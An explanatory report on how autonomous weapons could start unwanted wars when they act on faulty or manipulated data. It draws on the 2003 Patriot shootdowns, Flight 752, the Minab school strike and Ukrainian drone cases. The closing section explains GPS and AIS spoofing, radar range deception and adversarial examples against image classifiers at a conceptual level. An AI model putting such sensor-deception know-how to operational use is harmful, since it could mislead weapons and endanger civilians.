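# Strategic miscalculation when autonomous weapons act on distorted or manipulated data

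## How autonomous weapons turn data into attacks, and why this might start unwanted fights

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. The people who launch it still set limits, such as where it flies, how long it may search, and what kinds of object it may hit. Its sensors and software determine the rest, including whether such an object is present. Older designs follow fixed rules, such as homing on a radio signal that matches a stored pattern. Newer ones often use machine learning, in which engineers train a model on many labelled examples instead of writing rules for recognising a tank, for example.

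An autonomous weapon acts on data, and data can be wrong. A sensor may fail, a map may be out of date, or an enemy may send the weapon a false signal. The weapon may then carry out an attack that nobody on the launching side wanted. During a war, such an attack adds to the harm. During a crisis between two states that have not yet started shooting, it could start the fighting, because the government that was attacked may conclude that the other side meant it. A strategic miscalculation is a government's decision about war or escalation that rests on a false belief about events or the opponent's intent.

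### One engagement from sensor to strike

Suppose an air force sends out a drone to find and destroy enemy air-defence radars, and lets it fire without human approval. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, uses a similar drone as a hypothetical case. Designers divide the work in different ways, but the drone has to complete roughly six steps.

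The drone first collects raw measurements, each with a time and a direction. A radio receiver picks up radar pulses, a camera records the ground, and a satellite receiver and motion sensors estimate the drone's own position. The radio receiver cannot detect a radar that its crew has switched off.

Next, the software combines readings to place the radar on a map. A single reading from the receiver usually gives a direction but no distance, so the software finds where the directions from several readings along the flight path cross, or adds reports that other aircraft send over a data link. This requires accurate clocks and positions, and a way to tell whether two reports concern the same radar. If the drone's estimate of its own position is off by a kilometre, the radar will appear on the map about a kilometre from its true location.

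The software then classifies what it has detected by comparing the signal with a library of known radars or running the camera image through a trained model. It produces a label and a score, such as "enemy surveillance radar, 0.93". *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) argues that the promised precision of these weapons depends entirely on this step, since the software can only aim at things that somebody has already turned into categories. The score describes how well the input fits what the model has learned. It is easily mistaken for the probability that the object really is an enemy radar, which nobody on the ground may know.

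To decide whether to attack, the software checks the label against rules that people wrote before take-off. These might cover permitted target types, the search area, a time window, a minimum score and sites to leave alone. The decision also requires facts about the surroundings, such as whether civilians are nearby, and about politics. A radar receiver can't measure whether two countries are at war, so a person has to put that information into the rules and keep it current.

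To fire, an autonomous weapon needs an aim point, a route and information about anything in its way. The age of the data matters because a mobile radar can drive away between classification and impact.

Last, a person or machine has to assess the result. The drone may use its own sensors to judge whether to shoot again, and its operators will use the same information to tell their superiors what happened. A radar that goes silent after a strike may have been destroyed, or its crew may have turned it off to hide. This step gets less attention than the others, but it may matter as much for miscalculation because it gives the launching government its first account of the strike.

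Each step uses the output of the previous one as if it were correct. A bad position estimate at the start can therefore lead the weapon to fire accurately at the wrong place, even if every later component works as designed.

### Where people stand in the sequence

Scharre distinguishes three levels of human control over such a system. In semi-autonomous operation, a person approves each attack. The radar-hunting drone would send back an image and a location and wait for permission to fire. In supervised operation, the drone attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In fully autonomous operation, no person can intervene in time, perhaps because the drone has no communications link. Military writers often call these "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop".

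The labels describe a person's opportunity to act, regardless of how complicated the machine is. A simple radar-homing weapon can be fully autonomous, while a drone with advanced image recognition can be semi-autonomous if it waits for human approval. Supervision can also be mostly nominal. Scharre compares it to giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel in a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic, which provides only an illusion of control.

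The US Department of Defense counts both supervised and fully autonomous weapons as autonomous. It issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 text, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", expressly including supervised weapons that an operator can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the department had kept the core of its 2012 definition. The wording may change, however. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

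The department calls the outcome it wants to avoid an "unintended engagement." The 2012 directive, which Scharre quotes, defines this as a use of force that harms people or damages things that the weapon's operators "did not intend to be the targets" of American military action. The definition also includes excessive collateral damage, meaning harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The current directive, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still has the stated purpose of reducing the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to such engagements.

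The definition depends on what the operators intended, so a weapon can work exactly to specification and still produce an unintended engagement, even when it correctly identifies a real enemy radar. Scharre describes a drone patrolling a tense area that attacks a target it would be lawful to hit in wartime, at a moment when its operators wanted no shooting at all. The drone's sensors work in that case, but it lacks information about the political situation, and the consequences could be worse than those of many plain malfunctions.

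### What autonomy adds to an ordinary error

Weapons without any autonomy, including rifles, also hit the wrong targets. Scharre isolates what autonomy changes by comparing weapons that could carry the same seeker, the device that finds and follows a radar's emissions, and asking what happens if that seeker makes the same mistake in each.

The HARM, a high-speed anti-radiation missile, flies for about four and a half minutes and steers itself after launch. Its crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar for it to be useful, so a person has in effect picked the target, and Scharre classes it as semi-autonomous. The Harpy, which he classes as fully autonomous, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a radar and then dives into it. It can stay up for more than two and a half hours, and its operators need to know only roughly where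 enemy radars might be. Scharre adds two hypothetical drones that could return to base and fly again.

| Weapon | Who picks the individual target | Time aloft | Wrong targets possible if the seeker fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The crew, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One per launch |
| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon, in flight | Over 2.5 hours | One per launch |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | A person, who approves each strike | Long enough to search a wide area | One per approval |
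| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The drone, in flight | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as its missiles allow |

A faulty seeker might mistake some civilian transmitters for enemy radars. For the HARM to attack one, the transmitter would have to lie inside the seeker's narrow field of view during a few minutes of flight. The Harpy has more than thirty times as long to come across one, and searches a much larger area. As an invented example, suppose that a faulty seeker meets a transmitter it would attack by mistake once in every ten hours of searching, on average and at random. The chance of at least one such meeting in a flight of *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is less than 1 per cent for four and a half minutes and about 22 per cent for two and a half hours. The true gap between the two weapons could be larger, because the Harpy covers more ground, or smaller, because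 a Harpy that finds a genuine radar early stops searching. The warhead and the fault are the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes from the Harpy's greater freedom to search.

When deciding whether to launch, a HARM crew can consider the particular radar, including whether it is near homes in a city, while a Harpy crew can judge only whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable in general. If either weapon goes astray, the crew can stop launching more, but a Harpy crew may be unable to recall any already in the air.

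A fully autonomous drone could do even more damage, since it could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Scharre calls the harm that a failing weapon can do before someone stops it its "damage potential." But the drone's most important feature for the start of a war is that it can be reused. A Harpy does not come back, so it cannot be sent on patrol, and launching one already amounts to a decision to use force. A reusable drone can patrol a border armed, in peacetime or during a crisis, while its software controls when it fires. As Scharre points out, a government that sends one may have handed over the decision to open hostilities.

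Governments may well choose not to do this, as Scharre concedes for ordinary peacetime. But he finds it plausible that they would in a period of tension, because the drone puts no pilot at risk, can react faster than a person, and can defend itself when an enemy jams its communications.

### Two cases from Ukraine

Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist, with the Harpy as one of few exceptions. That is now out of date. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have reportedly carried out fully autonomous attacks, though the quality of the evidence varies widely.

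On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *The New York Times* investigated the strike, relying on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and the specialists who examined the wreckage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarise the investigation in detail. According to this reporting, Russian operators directed the drone, a mass-produced fixed-wing model called the Molniya, towards the station, and onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks picked the final aim point. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering below.

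Several pieces of evidence support the claim that no pilot was in control. The Insider reports that the aircraft had no antennas for remote control. Ukrainian air-defence officials said it flew in a group of about half a dozen drones, none of which emitted radio signals. The investigators also recovered a small unencrypted computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin. This computer and modules from intact test drones contained terrain images for navigation and code listing the classes of object the drone had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own.

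Nearly all of this comes from one side in the war, and Nvidia's confirmation covers only the computer, not what it did on that flight. Still, the claim that the drone chose its own aim point seems well supported, because the missing antennas, the radio silence and the readable code all point to it. Other investigators could check this physical evidence. Which object the drone chose in its last seconds is more of an inference, because a list of target classes shows only what a drone was built to attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians under fully autonomous targeting, which is a narrower claim than some headlines suggest.

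The software was trained to find targets such as a propane tank at a petrol station, and no one has shown that it misidentified its target in this case. The flight path failed in the final approach, and the people who died were not the software's target. Whether their deaths would meet the American definition of an unintended engagement depends on what the Russian operators meant to hit and how much harm to bystanders they would accept, neither of which can be determined from the wreckage.

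The other case, from Ukraine, rests on much thinner evidence. According to Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), *New Scientist* published a claim on 10 June 2026 by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, about a test two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that he spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy and described ten quadcopters that went to the front in what he called "Terminator Mode". He said the drones had no link to their operators, sent back no video and would kill everything they found in a given area. His company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

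This account comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and games entrepreneur who now has a drone start-up, and qualifies the story with "if accurate". Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that he is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones, and that this system does require a person at the last step. If the drones in his account had no video and no link, they could not report what they hit, so any knowledge of the deaths must come from someone who checked another way. The claim may still be true. If it is, the drones did little classifying in the sense described above, because who died depended mostly on where the boundary of the search area was set.

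Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told *The New York Times* that Kyiv had tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, Tom's Hardware reports. The United States is also organising for autonomous warfare. On 30 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to prepare for a separate command for it, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

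These cases show that such weapons are in use. They provide little evidence about whether the weapons could start a war, since Russia and Ukraine were already fighting one.

### The argument in six premises

The case for expecting unwanted fights runs as follows.

1. **Inputs will sometimes be wrong.** Sensors break, maps age, and battlefields come to differ from the examples on which engineers trained a model. Data of this sort are distorted without anyone having meant it.

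2. **Adversaries can make inputs wrong on purpose.** They can jam a signal, set out decoys, or use spoofing, which means sending false signals that a receiver takes for genuine ones. In Zaporizhzhia, Tom's Hardware reports, the defences now include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition.

3. **Human checks will miss some of these errors.** A person who approves or supervises an attack often has little to go on besides what the system displays, and may have only moments to look at it.

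4. **Opposing systems can amplify an error.** If one side's drone fires by mistake and the other side's defences answer automatically, the first side's systems may register a real attack and respond to that.

5. **Speed can outrun correction.** An exchange between machines may be over, or may have spread, before anybody with the authority to stop it understands that it has begun.

6. **Governments may misread the result.** A state that has lost a radar station to a foreign drone has no access to the classifier's score or the operators' orders. It has wreckage, casualties and a suspicion, and it has to decide what the other government intended.

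The US Department of Defense had accepted much of the first two premises by 2012, when it listed causes of failure ranging from coding errors and malfunctions to "jamming, spoofing, decoys", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Human Rights Watch reports that the 2023 directive includes a similar list.

Each premise is a factual claim that needs its own test. Either an accident or deception is enough to start the sequence, and a good human check could stop it there. Interaction and speed affect whether one bad shot leads to more. The last premise matters most politically, because a government that correctly recognises an accident can demand an apology and compensation, while one that mistakes the accident for an attack may go to war.

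## Errors in sensor data that nobody intended

The first premise is that an autonomous weapon's inputs will sometimes be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Hardly anyone disputes this in general, but people disagree about whether such errors are rare and fixable. The answer depends partly on how an ordinary data fault leads the system to classify an object with enough confidence to fire on it.

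### Four faults and how each becomes a wrong label

*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), which summarizes work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists the most common data problems in autonomous systems as incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and differences between development and deployment data. Dividing these problems slightly differently, into missing data, inaccurate data, stale data, and data unlike the system's training data, makes it easier to follow a fault through a weapon. Stale data need their own category because they were once correct, so comparing them with their original source will not reveal the error. An enemy can cause any of the four problems deliberately, but wear, weather and poor record-keeping can also cause them.

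The faults enter when the software combines sensor readings, a step called sensor fusion. Fusion produces a "track", a running estimate of an object's position and motion, which then goes to the classifier.

Designers have to decide how software will interpret missing data. Air-defence systems, for example, send an aircraft a coded radio signal and listen for a coded reply, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). A hostile missile never replies, so designers may treat the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility. If a friendly jet's transponder, the device that sends the reply, has failed, the software then treats the missing reply as evidence of an attack.

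Inaccurate data are most dangerous when the error is constant. Suppose that a crew has set up a radar one degree off true, and that each reading also has a random error of about 500 metres. At a range of 50 kilometres, the misalignment makes every target appear about 870 metres to one side of its real position. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the random error to about 50 metres, because random errors tend to cancel out, but leaves the 870-metre error unchanged. Software that estimates its accuracy from the scatter of the readings will then report a position accurate to about 50 metres, when the actual error is about seventeen times that. These figures are invented, but more readings from any misaligned sensor will make such software report greater accuracy without correcting the misalignment.

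Stale data can be wrong about where something is, as when a mobile radar has moved, or about what it is, as when a military building has been converted to civilian use. A new photograph may then confirm the building's recorded location, and this match can make the whole record look reliable, including the outdated classification of the building as military.

A classifier can misclassify data that differ from its training data. A typical image classifier can assign only the categories its engineers gave it. It computes a raw score for each category and then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. The usual formula, softmax, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for all categories. Suppose a model's only categories are "radar vehicle", "lorry" and "bus", and its camera picks up a combine harvester. If the raw scores are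 5 for "radar vehicle", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "bus", the formula gives "radar vehicle" 94 per cent. This means only that the harvester resembles a radar vehicle more than it resembles a lorry or a bus, because the calculation leaves out the possibility that it is none of them.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, explain conceptually how such weaknesses pass from one component to another. They distinguish a system's accuracy from its stability, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and from its robustness near the edge of the conditions it was designed for. They also consider how it handles uncertainty. A system that ignores how reliable each input is will struggle when an unreliable reading contradicts a reliable one, and a system that cannot report the uncertainty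 in its output makes things harder for whoever acts on it. Engineers have methods for measuring this uncertainty, but they note that AI systems routinely lack them.

Good design can dampen an error as it passes from one component to the next. Larwood and colleagues give the example of an indicator that shows green above 50 per cent and red below it. If the reading hovers around 50, the indicator keeps switching between the two colours, and the next component can steady the signal by reacting only to larger changes. If the next component is as sensitive as the first, it may amplify the error.

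### Expected as a class, hard to foresee singly

*Known Unknowns*, a UNIDIR report on data problems in military autonomous systems (Holland Michel, 2021), explains that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate, and similar to the data used to develop and test it. Battlefields are harsh, change quickly, contain people who want the system to fail, and vary more than any sample engineers could gather in advance. Holland Michel concludes that these systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", which he calls known unknowns.

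Soldiers can watch for a sensor error only if they know about it. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two examples. If tests reveal that a targeting camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers will know to look out for that mistake. If an infrared sensor identifies the heat of several clustered radiators as a group of people, and this never came up in testing, they will have no reason to doubt the reading until the shooting is over. The magazine also describes an October 2020 sales demonstration in which an executive praised an algorithm's ability to tell military from civilian vehicles, while the video marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets.

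Holland Michel's argument creates a legal problem that Spazian and colleagues call a paradox. It may be impossible to hold someone responsible for a particular failure that nobody could have anticipated. Yet everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, which may itself be a reason to anticipate harm.

UNIDIR's (2021) announcement of the report quoted Holland Michel as calling autonomous systems "unique" among complex weapons because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The claim that failures are inevitable is persuasive for any system that many people use for long enough, but "unforeseeable" is too strong as a general description, because in some of the cases below people had known about the faulty part for years.

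### Why a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

Even a classifier that rarely errs can produce mostly false alarms if real threats are rare enough. In an illustrative case, an air-defence system follows 10,000 tracks, 10 of them hostile. Its classifier detects 99 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On average, it flags 9.9 of the hostile tracks and 99.9 of the other 9,990. Only 9 per cent of these roughly 110 flagged tracks are hostile.

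The general formula, a form of Bayes' rule, is

share of flagged tracks that are hostile = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of all tracks that are hostile (here 0.001), *d* is the detection rate (0.99) and *f* is the false-alarm rate (0.01). Statisticians call *p* the base rate. If half of all tracks were hostile, as they might be during a mass missile attack, 99 per cent of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

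In a crisis, before fighting starts, nearly everything a weapon detects in the sky is an airliner, a routine patrol or sensor noise. This low base rate of real attacks matters for the outbreak of wars, because a weapon tuned for heavy fighting could work well during a war but raise mostly false alarms in the weeks before it.

A second sensor can make a flag much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. In the example, the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 999 before classification, and a flag multiplies them by 99, because the classifier flags hostile tracks 99 times as often as harmless ones. If an equally good second sensor with independent errors agrees, the odds are multiplied by 99 again, which brings the share of hostile tracks to about 91 per cent. If the second sensor makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, its agreement adds no information and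 the odds do not change.

Most real pairs of sensors fall in between. They may look through the same fog, rely on the same satellite clock, or use classifiers trained on the same images. The table below adds a case in which the second sensor is certain to repeat one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms and otherwise errs independently.

| Tracks flagged by | Hostile tracks flagged | Other tracks flagged | Share that is hostile |
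|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Both of two sensors, independent errors | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Both of two sensors, one false alarm in ten shared | 9.8 | 10.9 | 47% |
| Both of two sensors, identical errors | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |

A small overlap in errors removes much of the benefit. If designers assume that the errors are independent when a tenth of them are shared, they will believe that the system is right nine times in ten when it is right only about half the time.

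### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries faced few threats among many friendly objects. They shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also describes a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

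The first aircraft hit was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, the Patriot's computer misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, like the HARM. It identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered many missiles available around the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

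The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, most likely because of a power failure that gave its crew no warning. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board thought poor communications might explain this, since the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. Poor communications also left the battery crew without a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's flight path changed.

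According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials at US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to a failure of the aircraft's transponder. Central Command's investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board named the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The accounts are compatible. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, as the British board agreed, but a system that treats an unanswered query as a sign of a missile needs its other criteria for a missile to be narrower.

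In April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the operators of two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The batteries used the same kind of radar and the same approach to classification, so their errors were probably far from independent, even though their agreement may have looked like strong confirmation to the command centre. This is an example of the correlated error in the table above, but the published figures are not enough to calculate how strong the correlation was.

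Enemy missiles were also very rare compared with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, against some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With about 60 Patriot units watching, there were millions of opportunities for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft. The system shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, but these were two of only eleven targets it engaged. The batteries had deployed with software, training and procedures suited to heavy missile attacks, which did not occur.

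The board's findings also suggest that these failures could have been foreseen. It wrote that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, that this was "not exactly a surprise", and that many training exercises had shown the same thing. People failed to predict the combination of this familiar fault with broad criteria and a cut-off battery.

Both shootdowns were semi-autonomous, because the computer classified the targets and people fired or approved the firing. The British inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, but it means that the battery was working without a full link to its headquarters. The machine still played a large role. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and noted that operators had learned in training to trust the software.

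The US Army has since tightened the rules. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot crews may now engage aircraft only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. They may use either manual or automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The rule therefore protects an aircraft only if the system recognises it as one. In 2003 the system labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile. The same mistakes today would put both aircraft in the group that crews usually engage automatically.

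### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were on alert for retaliation. Of the cases here, this one is closest to the situation the wider argument describes, a tense period in which both sides expect another attack.

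In its final report of March 2021, Iran's civil aviation authority traced the error to a misaligned radar. The crew had moved their mobile missile unit and failed to realign it with true north, so the directions it showed were off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but on the crew's display it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator judged it a threat, could not reach his command centre, and launched two missiles without the required permission.

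A misalignment of this kind is hard to detect from the radar's data alone. It rotates every position around the radar by the same angle, so distances, speeds and altitudes remain correct, every track looks smooth, and the data are internally consistent. The airliner was broadcasting its position by transponder as normal, and comparing the radar track with this independent source would have exposed the error.

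Automation played a smaller part here than in the Patriot cases. According to Iran, the radar gave a false direction, and a person classified the target and fired. But Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and Canada and Ukraine, which had lost citizens in the attack, objected that the report offered too little evidence for its conclusions. The misalignment is a plausible explanation, but outsiders have not been able to verify it fully.

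### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and its grounds. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

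The school lay beside a site of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 show both within one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. An American intelligence analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. Officials reviewed the building again in later years but did not correct that database.

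Commanders also had a more general warning. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the targeting platform flagged records that needed rechecking, and that commanders set these alerts aside to move quickly. Much of the data for the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites near the end of the queue. This order makes sense for finding targets that may have moved, but it overlooks the possibility that a building's use has changed.

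The United States has not officially disclosed what part, if any, AI played in choosing the target. The available account comes from unnamed officials who described an internal Pentagon investigation to news organisations. They said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence from many sources and speeds up target processing. According to Zee News, these staff expected Maven to catch old or conflicting information, but it did not. According to the same account, nothing suggests that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data.

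Some news outlets have emphasised AI more in their headlines. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of the same unreleased review, but the findings it describes also include outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. On present evidence, people approved a target from an outdated record, and AI may have helped them do so faster. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said this pace left less time for checks.

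Minab was not an autonomous attack, because a Tomahawk flies to a target that people have set, but autonomous weapons would draw on the same kind of records. If an autonomous weapon's operators had taken its search area and list of protected sites from the same database, it too would have treated the school as part of a military compound. An onboard camera might have picked out the football pitch, but that would have helped only if engineers had trained the software to recognise schools and set it to prioritise the camera over the map.

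### Whether better sensors and more data would remove the problem

Engineers can fix many of these problems. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check on each aircraft after take-off. The board had found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during its mission, so a check after take-off could well have saved it. Better sensors would also reduce errors. In the earlier example, cutting a single sensor's false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would make it perform as well as two independent sensors, with about 91 per cent of its flags correct.

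Evidence from self-driving cars makes it doubtful that progress will eliminate the problem. Militaries rarely share the failures of their AI systems, so Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, uses data on self-driving cars, whose operators must report crashes to the American road-safety regulator. Cummings classes 50 per cent of California's self-driving car crashes in 2023 as possible false detections, in which a car braked hard for an obstacle that was not there and another vehicle hit it from behind. Unexpected actions by other people accounted for 33 per cent, missed detections for 10 per cent and planning mistakes for 7 per cent.

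Designers had anticipated only the missed detections and the planning mistakes, which together accounted for 17 per cent of the crashes. The other problems became apparent once the cars were on public roads. Shadows and a low sun are suspected causes of the phantom obstacles, but nobody knows for certain, and Cummings writes that no solution is known.

These figures need some caution because Cummings infers the "possible" false detections from the pattern of the crash, and about 30 per cent of crashes involving human drivers are also rear-end collisions. The percentages are shares of crashes, so they don't measure how often the cars crash. The data are three years old, and companies have changed their software since. None of this affects the most important finding here, that the most common failures were ones the designers had not planned for, after years of development.

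Adding sensors has not eliminated these errors either. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but they have still hit poles and gates and driven into flooded roads. Lidar cannot measure the depth of water and has trouble with long, very thin objects.

Software can lose information even when the sensors work. In San Francisco in late 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car owned by the company Cruise. The car detected her and braked, but struck her, and its accelerometers registered the collision. She ended up underneath the car, where it had no sensors, and the software proceeded as if she were no longer there. The car then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. As with the silent transponder, the designers had treated missing data as a fact about the world.

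This problem is harder for weapons developers than for makers of self-driving cars. The cars travel the same streets every day, and engineers can study each crash and correct the software. A weapon may sit in storage for years and then face new terrain, new equipment and an enemy that has adapted in the meantime. Cummings argues that simulation alone cannot prepare a data-driven system for these changes and calls for physical test ranges, though the US government has cut its AI testing workforce. Ranges would catch more faults, but testers would still have to choose which conditions to include.

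Designers could instead make a weapon hold its fire whenever it meets something unfamiliar. This is probably the best answer, and for a reusable drone on patrol in peacetime, missing a target may do little harm. But the weapon must first recognise that the situation is unfamiliar. Larwood and colleagues warn that a system may struggle to detect when it has reached the edge of the conditions it was built for, and they describe how to validate those conditions as an open research question. When an air-defence battery detects what appears to be an incoming missile, holding fire also puts its crew at risk, which is why the Patriot's operators had learned to shoot early.

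## Deliberate manipulation of what a weapon perceives

The Tornado's silent transponder and Iran's misaligned radar produced false threats by accident. An adversary can produce them on purpose and time them to do the most damage. The second premise, that adversaries can make a weapon's inputs wrong, is undisputed in its broad form, since armies have always used decoys and camouflage. It is less clear whether an adversary could make an autonomous weapon attack a party that its owner wants to leave alone.

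### Four routes into the weapon

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Jacobs, in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, compares them to the power of a 20-watt light bulb spread across the entire Earth. A nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them with a stronger signal (spoofing). Software can usually detect jamming because the receiver loses its position, but spoofing produces a wrong position that looks normal. Because a weapon's search area is often defined in map coordinates, a spoofed weapon could search a neighbouring country while its software registers that it is inside the permitted area.

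Ships also broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to avoid collisions. Ordinary AIS messages contain no proof of who sent them. A false AIS track can appear because spoofing has misled a real ship's navigation receiver, or because somebody has made up messages for a ship that is elsewhere or doesn't exist.

Radar can be deceived in a similar way. It measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse, which travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. A device that records the pulse and returns it ten microseconds late creates an echo that seems to come from 1.5 kilometres further away, because the radar calculates distance as half the pulse's round trip.

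Physical decoys and camouflage change the scene itself. They work because sensors detect a tank or an enemy radar only indirectly, by measuring a shape, a patch of heat or a radio emission that usually goes with one, and a cheap object can have the same features.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The alteration exploits how the model adds up evidence. Suppose a simple classifier computes its raw score for "radar vehicle" by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adding up the results. If random noise shifts every pixel up or down by 0.05, most of the shifts cancel out, and the score typically changes by about 0.05. An attacker who knows the weights can shift each pixel by the same 0.05 in whichever direction lowers the score, so that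 no shifts cancel out and the score falls by 5. For the combine harvester in the earlier example, this would cut "radar vehicle" from 94 per cent to 9 per cent and put "lorry" in first place. Real models are more complicated, but they respond to small changes in an image enough like this sum for an attacker to calculate which changes will help.

The altered input can be a physical object. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the RAND Corporation, mentions a 3D-printed turtle whose pattern led an image classifier to label it a rifle. Harvard's Belfer Center describes how a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car's software read a stop sign as a green light.

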